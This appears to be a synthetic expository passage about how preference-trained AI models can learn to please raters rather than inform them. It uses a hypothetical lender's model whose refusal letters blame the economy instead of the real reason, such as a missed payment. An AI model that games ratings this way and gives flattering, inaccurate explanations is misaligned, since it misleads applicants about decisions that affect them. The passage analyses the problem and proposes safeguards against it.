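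One reason for concern is how developers train these models. People tend to prefer long and detailed responses, and Kim and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences is probably why models add explanations to their answers without being asked. A model that adapted to one reader's ratings could learn her preferences in the same way, giving her longer and more assured letters if she rated them higher, whether or not they helped her. Her satisfaction would not show that the letters helped, just as the higher ratings in Truss and colleagues' study did not show that people had understood more.

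Suppose a lender's model writes refusal letters and learns that applicants complain less when the letter blames the economy. The letters would become more acceptable to applicants but less accurate about the actual reason, which might be a missed payment. To prevent this, the lender could first take the reasons from the scoring formula, then let the model choose only their wording and order, much as Munduku fixed the sentences and varied only their order.

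The lender would also need a measure of success other than ratings, such as whether applicants can predict the program's decision in a new case. A rewritten letter has improved applicants' understanding if more of them can make that prediction, but if they are only more satisfied, the letter may just be more persuasive.
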